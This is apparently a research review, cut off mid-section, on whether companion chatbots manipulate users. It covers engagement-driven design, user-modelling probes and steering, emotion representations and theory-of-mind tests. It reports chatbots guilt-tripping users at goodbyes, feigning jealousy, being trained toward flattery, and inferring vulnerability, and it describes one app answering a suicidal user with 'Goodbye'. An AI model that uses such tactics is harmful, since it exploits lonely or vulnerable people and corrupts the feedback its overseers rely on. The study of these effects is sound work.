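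The robot's owner can see the broken vases, but a companion chatbot may change the person who is supposed to notice the damage. Suppose Theo flatters Ines until she expects flattery from everyone. Her ratings will go up, but the developer will no longer learn much from them about whether Theo is good for her. Kirk and colleagues think such changes may be most worrying when neither the user nor the system intends them, since there is no attacker to guard against.

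They also suspect that studies of political persuasion underestimate how persuasive a sustained relationship could be, because they typically look at single exchanges. Bengio and colleagues offer some support for this, reporting that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find its content persuasive. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that companions may gain influence by adapting to a user's personality and tastes.

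The growth view combines how capable chatbots are with how long people talk to them, but the two can vary independently. A company could limit a highly capable companion to twenty minutes a day, or run a mediocre one that people talk to all evening. If the hours matter most, much of the danger comes from whatever keeps people talking, which brings the growth view close to the product view.

### Designs that pay

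Dark patterns are interface designs that trick or push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A subscription might take one click to start and a phone call to cancel, or the button for refusing a discount might read "No thanks, I like paying more" to make users feel guilty. Neither design requires artificial intelligence. Kirk and colleagues connect research on dark patterns to chatbots by warning of "dark AI", in which a company deliberately uses subtle social cues to make users easier to manipulate.

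For companion apps, the argument starts with revenue, which De Freitas and colleagues say is tied directly to engagement. A company that wants more engagement will test different designs and keep the ones that increase it. Suppose it tries two replies to a goodbye, one plain and one that sounds hurt. The test records how many minutes people stay, but not whether they stayed out of pleasure or guilt. If people stay longer after the hurt reply, a company that chooses designs by this measure will adopt it, even if nobody there thinks of it as manipulation. The reply can be a stock line, so the company doesn't need an especially good model.

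Earlier chatbots support the claim that a modest model is enough. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, ran on simple hand-written rules. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. In 2021 Barnes described how Replika guilt-tripped its users. Some users advised others to close the app when they weren't using it, because their companions had complained of suffering when left alone. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) found that Replika companions promised to do anything to keep a user and expressed jealousy when users mentioned their human relationships.

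Some companies have explicitly designed chatbots for engagement. According to Burtell and Woodside, the designers of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session. It averaged 23, compared with nine in text conversations between people. A high number doesn't prove manipulation, since people also keep talking when they enjoy the company, but optimising for turns rewards anything that prolongs the conversation, including making users feel guilty about leaving.

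Companies can also sell the relationship itself. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Replika charged $19.99 a month for relationship features, including the option to make the companion a partner or spouse, and that about half of its users had designated theirs as a romantic partner. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that such companies exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. The groups that complained to the FTC make much the same argument about Luka.

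Making a companion seem human could also make guilt more effective at influencing users. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users who believe that a chatbot has emotional needs can come to feel an illusory mutual obligation. Replika's chief executive has said of something that is always there and never criticises you, "how can you not fall in love with that?" Critics can read this remark as a design goal, but it can also be read as an explanation of why lonely people like the app.

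If the business model causes the manipulation, a companion app with different incentives should manipulate less. De Freitas and colleagues included the wellness app Flourish in their study of goodbyes because they expected it not to use emotional manipulation. If it didn't, that would show that companion apps can avoid manipulating users. It wouldn't show that other apps manipulate users because of money, since Flourish also has a different purpose and probably different instructions and users.

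The economic incentives are also mixed, because a user who feels manipulated may cancel. A company that looks only at how long people chat tonight could adopt a design that loses it customers by the end of the year.

Training is a harder problem for the product view. A charity that trained a free chatbot on thumbs-up ratings would earn nothing from flattery, but the training could still create what Carroll and colleagues call an incentive to flatter. Defenders of the product view can rightly reply that choosing what to train on is itself a product decision, but the fault would then lie in that choice, and a ban on advertising or upgrade prompts wouldn't correct it.

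### Harder to influence than people fear

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris, has developed the fullest theory behind the sceptical view. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he argues that communication can survive only if, on average, it benefits listeners as well as speakers. If listening usually harmed people, they would have evolved to stop, much as cave-dwelling animals lose their sight.

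Mercier thinks that humans started out suspicious and slowly became more open to what others tell them, roughly the reverse of what many people imagine. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust each other, usually ignore a person who points to show them where something is. Humans accept far more information from others, and can do so because they check what they hear and who is saying it. Mercier calls this "open vigilance".

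One objection is that these abilities evolved for small groups and may not protect people from modern advertisers with research departments. Mercier accepts that people sometimes believe things they shouldn't, but he thinks they are generally too hard to influence and more often reject things they should believe. People who refuse vaccines, for example, have usually heard the accurate account and dismissed it.

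In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) apply this scepticism to generative AI, arguing that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so making more of it will have little effect. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would rarely see the improved fakes. To tip the balance towards misinformation, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times more than it increased the appeal of reliable news. Personalised messages still have to reach people and hold their attention, and personalisation has usually added little to their effect. Simon and colleagues see the alarm as one in a long series of moral panics about new technology, which come partly from assuming that other people are gullible.

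Sceptics can cite plenty of broader research on persuasion. In a 2018 analysis of 40 field experiments, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that campaign contact had a negligible effect on vote choice in American general elections. Alexander Coppock and colleagues tested 49 political advertisements on 34,000 people and found that the advertisements moved opinions of candidates by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Even the well-known "foot in the door" technique, asking for a small favour before a large one, explains only 2 or 3% of the variation in whether people comply.

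Conversations with AI have produced larger effects than that, so "small" is no longer a fair summary of the effects measured in research on conversations. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

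Sceptics can still reasonably reply that people in these experiments had agreed to take part and paid attention. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to go on consuming little political news and lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult. They think fears about persuasion will probably outstrip reality, and worry more about governments building their preferred narratives into AI. People can also learn to resist some of this persuasion. In two experiments with 3,208 people, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a warning reduced the persuasive effect by about 48%.

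Other writers question whether persuasiveness is bad. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, says it is a good thing. If people change their minds because a chatbot gives them relevant facts, they are doing what most of us would want, provided the facts are true.

Sceptics can also point to what users say about AI companions. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one user said chatbots helped with panic attacks better than humans did, and others described relief from boredom and loneliness. But a user in the same study had become so dependent on chatbots for emotional support that it was harder to seek help from friends, family or professionals. Comments like these can't show how common either experience is.

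The sceptical case is strongest when a stranger is trying to change someone's politics, and it applies much less to companion chatbots. Simon and colleagues mention in a footnote that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". Their evidence also doesn't cover attempts to keep a user chatting or sell them an upgrade, which don't require changing the user's beliefs about the world.

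Barnes and Mercier use nearly the same evolutionary argument and differ mainly over how far it extends. Barnes applies it to short contact with people we have no reason to trust. A companion chatbot that has remembered a user's birthday and given sensible advice for six months may pass many of the checks that protect people from strangers. Mercier could answer that people keep checking their friends too, and that a companion that gave bad advice would lose their trust. Which of them is right about companions depends on what happens over months of use.

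### The questions that divide them

The predictions below are what each view implies for the questions researchers have begun to test, since none of these writers has set out a full list.

| Question | Growth view | Product view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do chatbots form a picture of the person they talk to? | Yes, and better models form richer ones that shape their replies. | Perhaps, but the most common tactics work without one. | They make some guesses, but these add little to their influence. |
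| Does persuasion require reasoning about the other person's mind? | It helps, and will help more as models improve. | No. The same stock line works on most people. | Mostly not. Good information does most of the work. |
| Does training on user approval produce manipulation? | Yes, even if nobody intends it. | Yes, if a company chooses approval or engagement as its target. | It may in simulations, but real users will often object. |
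| Do appeals at parting keep users talking? | Yes, and tailored appeals will work better than stock ones. | Yes, and apps that profit from engagement will use them most. | Briefly, and some users will leave in annoyance. |
| What do months of companion use do to people? | Influence and dependence increase with time. | The results depend on how the company designs the app. | Most people change little, and many benefit. |
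| Does manipulative ability grow with model size and personal data? | Yes, with both. | Not much, once a model can hold a conversation. | The gains are small and level off. |
| What can product rules and laws prevent? | Some harm, but a stronger model may influence people in ways the rules don't cover. | Most of it, if the rules reach design and revenue. | Deception and harm to children. Broader rules could cost users real benefits. |

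All sides could accept that a chatbot infers a user's age or mood, but they would disagree about what happens when an experimenter changes only that inference. If the chatbot then becomes much more or less persuasive, the growth view gains support. If its persuasiveness doesn't change, the inference may be real but unimportant.

People who hold the growth view also disagree more about the role of reasoning than the table suggests. Barnes thought that standard tactics and short-term planning would be enough for moderate persuasion, so evidence that chatbots persuade without working out what someone believes would fit her argument quite well. It would be stronger evidence against the idea that the danger will come as chatbots get better at understanding other minds.

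The growth and product views both expect a badly chosen training target to produce bad behaviour, so their disagreement about training is mostly over what to blame. Sceptics differ from both if they expect users to notice manipulation and rate it poorly. The appeals chatbots make when users say goodbye are a better test of the product view, especially if researchers can compare apps that use similar models but make money in different ways.

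The best test of the growth view would be a study that varied model size while keeping the app's instructions and training target fixed. If larger models were no more effective at manipulation, most of the remaining danger would come from design and from time spent with users. If they were much more effective, rules written for today's apps would need regular revision. For example, a ban on guilt-tripping users who say goodbye would do little to prevent a companion from using subtler ways to make Ines stay.

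## Do chatbots form a picture of the person they talk to?

Asking a chatbot what it has inferred about its user is a poor way to find out. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they arrived at a reply. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites earlier work in which models adjusted their replies to a user's apparent background but didn't acknowledge this when asked. Both studies therefore also examined the models' internal workings.

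To show that a chatbot has a user model, researchers have to find information about the user in its activations and demonstrate that changing that information changes what the chatbot writes. The first is much easier, and the best-known results are of that kind.

### How a probe works

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer using the surrounding text. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, each list has 5,120 numbers, and nobody designed any of them to represent age or gender.

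A probe estimates a property of the user, such as gender, from the whole list of activations. To build one for gender, a researcher collects conversations labelled by the user's gender, runs them through the model and saves the activations at a fixed point in each. Training sets the probe's 5,120 weights, one for each number in the list, without changing the language model. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the user is, say, female. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations that weren't used in training.

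Chen and colleagues needed thousands of labelled conversations but found no suitable set of real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write them. A prompt might say that the user was male and that the conversation should reflect this. The models produced 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns. To check the labels, the researchers asked GPT-4 to guess the users' attributes. Its guesses matched the labels in 88% of the age conversations, 93% of those for gender and 95% of those for social class. GPT-4 usually couldn't infer a user's education unless the user stated it.

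They then added the beginning of a reply, "I think the gender of this user is", to the end of each conversation and trained the probe on the activations at the word "is". The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on the 20% of conversations held back for testing. Age had four categories, from child to older adult, so guessing a user's age would have been right about 25% of the time.

### What the words alone give away

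Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a classifier that did about as well as the probes without using a language model. The classifier, trained on the same conversations, counts words, word pairs and short runs of letters, and gives more weight to the rarer ones. The probes' accuracies are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the model had inferred who it was talking to.

| Attribute | Guessing | Word counts | Probe |
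|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Social class | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Garg calls the word-count score the floor. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input, and the gap between them is the room a probe has to show that the model adds something. The share of that room a probe fills is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

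For gender, with the ceiling set at 1, the fraction is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25. Garg reports 0.27 because he worked from unrounded scores. The difference of two percentage points amounts to about ten of the 480 conversations that Chen and colleagues held back for gender, and the probe's score lies within the margin of error of the floor. For education, the formula gives −0.24. Garg prefers to compare the raw scores here, because the room between floor and ceiling is so small that a tiny difference produces a large fraction.

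Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their probes became more accurate in the model's later layers, which they took as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. But even in the best layers, the probes did no better than word counts. Accuracy may have risen only because later layers had combined clues from across the conversation at the one position the probes read.

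Garg's classifier relied partly on how GPT-3.5 writes such characters, rather than on clues about the user. When he trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

None of this shows that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model, as Garg says. The invented users were written to reveal their attributes, and when the wording reveals an attribute, a probe will score well whether or not the model has inferred anything about the user. To find out whether it has, researchers need conversations in which the wording alone doesn't reveal the attribute, or a different kind of experiment.

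### Changing the inference

Chen and colleagues also ran that different kind of experiment, using a technique called steering. A probe's weights define a direction in the model's activations, for example from "male" towards "female". The researchers added a multiple of that direction to the activations in ten of the model's layers while it wrote its reply. For each attribute they used 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and then had GPT-4 match each reply to the kind of user it was steered towards. With the better of two sets of probes, GPT-4 matched the replies correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions.

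A more troubling change came when the chatbot was asked about transport to Hawaii. It first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user would have had no way of knowing that the answer depended on the chatbot's assumption about their class.

Garg's objection doesn't apply to these results, because his method concerns what a probe can read and doesn't test what the model uses. But the researchers chose how strongly to steer the model, and strong steering shows what the model can be made to do, which may differ greatly from what it does in an ordinary chat. Steering towards "low income" might also make any text about travel sound cheaper, whoever the user is.

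Removing a signal from the model's activations is a better test, because it takes away only what the conversation put there. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared matched pairs of conversations in five models, one with an indirect demographic cue and one neutral. They found a signal in the activations that correlated with the change in the model's recommendations, at up to 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match). Removing the signal could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics.

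This is the best evidence here that models use a picture of the user without being made to, but the traits in that picture aren't neatly separate. When a conversation contained several cues, the models' internal signals for them largely combined, but the cues' effects on the recommendations didn't simply add up. Whether Yan and colleagues could remove one cue's influence without changing another's depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

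### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, look for the part of a model's activations that carries the answers it would give if questioned about the user, whether or not those answers are correct. "Belief" here means the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. The method has four steps.

1. The researchers show the model a conversation and ask a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. They record the probability of each answer and average over several wordings and orders of the options.
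2. They run the conversation through one copy of the model, the "teacher", and save its activations at the last position in a chosen layer. A first matrix compresses these 4,096 numbers to 128, which they call the user vector.
3. A second copy, the "student", gets the question about income but never sees the conversation. A second matrix expands the 128 numbers again and adds them to the student's activations.
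4. Training adjusts the two matrices until the student's answers match those recorded in the first step as closely as possible. Both copies of the language model stay fixed.

The student isn't given the conversation, so anything it gets right about this particular user must have come through the 128 numbers. The training measures the mismatch between the recorded probabilities and the student's with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly. For each option, the formula divides the recorded probability by the student's, takes the logarithm, and multiplies it by the recorded probability. The mismatch is the sum of the results. If the recorded probabilities for low, middle and high income were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the mismatch would be about 0.18.

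Holmov and colleagues trained the method on about 50,000 texts, nearly half of them real conversations with chatbots and the rest prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They asked about 13 attributes. Some are demographic, but others would be more useful to a manipulator, including how much the user trusts AI and whether they seem neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited.

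To edit the user vector from, say, "male" to "female", the researchers took the average vector for conversations where the model answered that the user was female, subtracted the average for "male", and wrote the difference into the model. They tested 86 edits on 50 conversations each. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits flipped 78% of the model's answers about the user. Ordinary steering of the same size, calculated from the full activations, flipped 21%, and a random vector flipped 13%.

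The comparison with ordinary steering slightly favors the user vector, because only the user vector was trained on the questions used in the test. The advantage was also smaller in OLMo-3-7B, at 23 percentage points, and in Qwen3-8B, at 13 points, where even a random vector flipped 27% of the answers. Still, altering such a small part of the activations is enough to change most of what a model says about its user.

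The edits weren't very precise. Changing one attribute also flipped the answers about the other 12 an average of 37% of the time. Some of that is expected, since a person with a higher income is more likely to have been to university. But suppose an experimenter makes Theo's model treat Ines as sad and finds that he pleads with her more. If the edit also made her seem more trusting, the experimenter couldn't tell which change caused the pleading.

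The flip rates cover only answers to questions about the user. The paper gives examples of changes in ordinary replies, such as a different protagonist in a story or a different film recommendation, but does not report how often they occur.

### Stated facts and natural conversation

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether researchers can learn about natural conversations from artificial ones. Following the approach of Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, they put a greeting and a cue about the user before an ordinary request, and trained probes on 15,000 such prompts. They scored the probes with a measure that counts rare categories as much as common ones, with a maximum of 1. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99 on new prompts with explicit cues but 0.43 on natural conversations. Scores for the other two models fell by nearly the same amount.

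Probes trained on natural conversations held up much better, scoring 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on explicit cues. That suggests a model represents a user who says she is a woman differently from one it only infers is a woman. Part of the drop may be due to the labels, which differed along with the type of text. In the natural conversations, the "correct" answer was the model's own best guess.

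Either way, this is another reason to be cautious about role-played users. A real user like Ines tells her companion chatbot about a shift that starts at six and a landlord who won't answer. She may go for weeks without saying anything that a role-playing model would write to signal "divorced woman of forty".

The average user vector suggests how the models represent a user by default, when there are no clues. In all three models, it corresponded to a European man who was middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning, though confidence was high only for the last trait. Most individual users' vectors were close to this average, so the models' picture of any one person seems to be largely this default with fairly small adjustments.

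### Personality and state of mind

Knowing that someone is anxious or can't bear to disappoint people is more useful to a manipulator than knowing their age or income. Psychologists usually describe personality by five broad traits, including neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and low mood. In 2024 Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate the five traits from people's Facebook status updates. The estimates correlated with the users' own questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, which was about as good as earlier software built for the purpose but accounts for only around 8% of the differences in people's scores.

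A chatbot can also learn about people by talking to them, not only from what they have already written. In a second study that year, Peters, Matz and Moran Cerf had people talk to a chatbot running on GPT-4. The correlation was about 0.22 when the chat was fairly natural and 0.44 when the chatbot had instructions to draw out information about personality. A companion app routinely asks about a user's day, family and worries, so it may be closer to the second case than a general assistant is. Even with a correlation of 0.44, the chatbot can be very wrong about any one person.

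These studies show what a model can infer about a user when asked, but Choi, Huang and colleagues looked for inferences it makes without being asked in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). As an example of the danger, they describe a model that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears. They trained decoders to translate a model's activations into statements about its user, and the decoders revealed more than direct questions did. The decoders also predicted how the model would behave after the researchers edited its activations, which would be unlikely if the decoders were only picking up stray vocabulary.

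Chatbots can sometimes work out who a particular user is. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) notes that programming tools may show the model a user's email address, and that models can identify some authors from their style alone. When leading models inferred that the user was one of certain well-known AI researchers, they could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects varied with the model and the person. Few users of companion apps are famous, but the result shows that current commercial models can also treat people differently because of who they seem to be.

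### Emotions inside Claude

The most detailed study of how a chatbot represents feelings is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a direction for each emotion, such as "sad" or "afraid", and they could then measure how strongly any new text activated it.

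Garg's kind of objection applies here too, because a story about grief uses the vocabulary of grief even if the word "grief" never appears. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried to sort such stories by emotion using static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged the vectors for all the words in a story, ignoring their order. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so he used a set covering 12 emotions that another model had written to the same instructions. The method picked the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, against about 8% for guessing.

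Word vectors can't explain everything that Sofroniew and colleagues found, as Barenholtz acknowledges. In one test, a user says they feel great, have taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol (paracetamol), and would like help getting more. The wording was otherwise identical, but the "terrified" signal in the model's later layers was much higher for the dangerous dose. The model had evidently combined the number with the words around it. But the signal reflected the danger of the situation rather than the mood of the user, who sounded cheerful in both versions.

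To separate the user's feelings from the chatbot's, the researchers generated dialogues in which they chose each speaker's emotion independently. They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, almost unrelated set for the emotion of the other party. Neither set was specific to the user or to Claude. Much the same directions appeared when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the model seems to track a user's feelings with the same mechanism it would use for a character in a novel.

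The model doesn't appear to keep a running record of speakers' emotions. Its emotion signals mostly tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the next few words. The researchers tried to train a probe to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state, including in scenes where the speaker hid it. The probe picked the correct hidden emotion from 15 options 76% of the time. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little emotional content, and the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of their training dialogues.

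Theo's model may have no internal representation of Ines's mood that stays at "sad" all evening, but it can still use her earlier message about her divorce, or a saved note about it, when it writes a goodbye. In practice, a companion app's memory store may determine how long a user's sadness affects the replies.

Two of Anthropic's examples concern vulnerability. In one, a user writes in confused technical jargon, and the model considers in its written reasoning whether the person might have symptoms that affect their perception, before settling on a patient reply. In the other, a user asks how to increase engagement among young, low-income players who spend heavily on a mobile game. The model identifies these players as vulnerable and declines to help. Claude can therefore recognise vulnerability, and in these examples it responded protectively. A companion app with different instructions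 and training would have the same ability but might not use it to protect people.

### Emotional mirroring in companion chats

Almost all of this evidence comes from general-purpose models. To study companion apps, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations for *Illusions of Intimacy*. Users had posted them in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums devoted to Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar apps. The researchers extracted the text and used a classifier to score each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions, including joy, sadness, anger and love.

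The emotions in the chatbots' replies tended to follow those in the users' messages. For each one-point rise in the joy of a user's message, the joy in the reply rose by about a third of a point. The figure was 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger. When a user first showed an emotion strongly, the chatbot's reply showed more of that emotion than usual. But the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than the users, and more joy and optimism.

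Chu and colleagues measured the similarity between each message and its reply, and report that the average, 0.46, is significantly above zero. This result is weaker than it looks, because the similarity was calculated from scores that can't be negative, so it can't fall below zero and almost any set of conversations would pass the test. In a better test, they compared how emotion changed over time in real pairs of user and chatbot and in randomly matched pairs. The real pairs were clearly more alike, which rules out the possibility that the apps sent the same cheerful replies to everyone.

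However, mirroring doesn't require much of a user model. A program trained to continue text will usually answer a sad message in a sad or gentle tone, and needs only that message to do so. The screenshots typically contain about five turns, too few to show whether an app had learned anything lasting about a person. As the researchers say, they are also a poor sample of ordinary use, because people post the funny and shocking exchanges. They also date from the early years of these apps, when the underlying models were much weaker.

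Some of the screenshots suggest that an app can echo a user's feelings and still miss what matters most about them. In one, a user writes that nobody would miss them and that they will try to end their life that night, and the chatbot replies "Goodbye". The researchers used GPT-4.1 to sort replies to harmful messages. It classed about 12% of the replies to talk of self-harm as polite or humorous refusals and about 27% as incoherent or no answer. These figures are rough, since only 61% of GPT-4.1's labels were right in a sample that people checked, but they don't suggest that the apps were carefully keeping track of who was at risk.

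### A test for vulnerability

None of these studies shows whether a companion app recognises that a user is easy to pressure and treats them differently for that reason. An experiment could answer this question for a given app, and outsiders could run the first half of that experiment.

To test how a chatbot responds to a trait such as Ines's dislike of letting people down, testers would write several hundred pairs of scripts and play out each pair over a few days on two new accounts, one for each script. In one script, the user would describe staying in a bad job for years because she couldn't face telling her boss. In the other, she would describe leaving the same job without a second thought. The scripts would match in length and subject and avoid words such as "guilt" or "lonely". Both users would then send the same goodbye, and people who didn't know which account was which would count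 the replies in which the chatbot tried to make the user feel guilty.

If 30% of the unbothered users and 40% of the others got such a reply, about 350 accounts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The testers should also run Garg's check by training a word-count classifier on half the scripts and testing it on the rest. If the classifier can't distinguish the two kinds of user, simple differences in vocabulary are unlikely to explain the result.

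Next they would delete any note about the job from the app's memory and repeat the goodbye. If the difference disappeared, the app had been relying on the note. If it remained while the earlier messages were still in the conversation, the inference was probably in the model's activations. Someone with access to the model would then have to remove the signal, as Yan and colleagues did, and see whether the guilt-inducing replies became equally common in both groups. They would also have to check that the removal hadn't changed the model's other impressions of the user, since the edits by Holmov and colleagues spread well beyond their target.

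If the app pleaded equally with everyone, that would favour the product view, on which a stock line is enough. If it pleaded less with users who hate letting people down, it would still be tracking their vulnerability, but using it to protect them. If it pleaded more with them, that would show that it singles them out, but not how it came to do so. Training on user approval might have taught it to, or it might be reasoning about what Ines believes and wants. Those possibilities need separate tests.

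Companies could run the whole experiment on their own systems. Outside researchers could run the second half only on open-weight models like those Character.AI adopted. Those models would lack the company's further training, which may be where an app learns how to handle goodbyes.

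## Does persuasion require reasoning about the other person's mind?

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether children can reason about what someone else believes. In the best known, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and while she is away Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer "in the basket", the child has to keep Sally's outdated belief separate from the facts, whereas a child who says "in the box" has only reported where the marble is.

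Another version uses a mislabeled container. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate.

### Early passes and failures

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 such stories to a series of models. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of them, GPT-3.5 solved 90%, and GPT-4 solved 95%. He suggested that something like theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language.

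Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made small changes to the stories that shouldn't confuse anyone who understands what Sam believes. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. A program that correctly answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but can't do 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

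Kosinski responded with a stricter test in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). Each task now included control stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of every story. A model passed a task only if it answered all 16 questions correctly. GPT-3.5's score fell to 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4's fell to 75%, which is about the level of six-year-olds.

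Some of the failures may have come from missing common sense rather than poor reasoning about minds. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model that misses this will get Sam's belief wrong even if it reasons well about how seeing something affects what a person believes.

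*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports that the strongest models now match people on many theory-of-mind tests but can still fail when a test's format changes. It also notes that a model may correctly predict what someone thinks and then fail to act on the prediction.

It is also unclear how much a model's success on theory-of-mind tests depends on reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. One group of components tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. The representation could be a belief, but it could also be a photograph taken before somebody moved the furniture. The researchers leave open whether the model also has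 mechanisms specifically for beliefs.

### The MindGames task

An onlooker in the Sally story can predict what she will do with a simple rule, that people look for things where they last saw them. Deliberately changing Sally's mind would take more. Planning theory of mind means using an understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them in conversation. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a game called MindGames to test people and OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before replying.

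A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as a school's budget, the choice of meals and animal welfare, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. The target starts out preferring a different proposal from the persuader's, and would choose the third if it knew everything. It chooses the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts of the missing four and doesn't learn the other two.

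The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" condition, but in the "hidden" condition has to ask about it or infer it from what the target says.

### A worked example

Suppose the target cares equally about cost, choice of meals and animal welfare. Each counts as +1 if it improves, −1 if it gets worse and 0 if it doesn't change.

| Proposal | Money | Choice | Animals | True total |
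|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wants A. The target doesn't know how A or C affects choice, or how B affects money or choice, and it counts anything unknown as zero. The target's totals therefore depend on what the persuader says.

| What the persuader reveals | A | B | C | Target picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
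| A's effect on choice | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, after a tie |
| C's effect on choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | C, after a tie |
| Both of these | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In a tie, the target sticks with the proposal it already preferred, so the persuader needs to reveal both the fact that favours A and the fact that counts against C. If the persuader reveals everything, the target chooses B.

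The right facts also depend on what the target wants. Suppose it dislikes having more choice, perhaps because a longer menu slows down the queue. The same two facts would lower A's total to −1 and raise C's to 2, making the target more sure of C. A persuader in the hidden condition who doesn't ask what the target wants can't know whether a fact will help or hurt.

### A target that ignores rhetoric

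In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest total. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and flattery or vivid language had no effect on it. Another model, GPT-4o, sorted the persuader's messages into questions and statements of fact so that the bot could respond.

A persuader can occasionally win by luck. If it states n of the nine facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of winning is

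(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of never mentioning either of the two facts that spoil the plan. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts then come up among the other seven. The formula counts an attempt as a failure if either spoiling fact is mentioned, although in the school example one of them alone might only produce a tie. A random persuader does best with six statements, succeeding 7.5% of the time. Moore and colleagues used 10% as the benchmark for chance in this experiment and 7.5% in the later ones.

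The table gives the success rates in all three experiments, with the number of games in brackets.

| Target | Target's values | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
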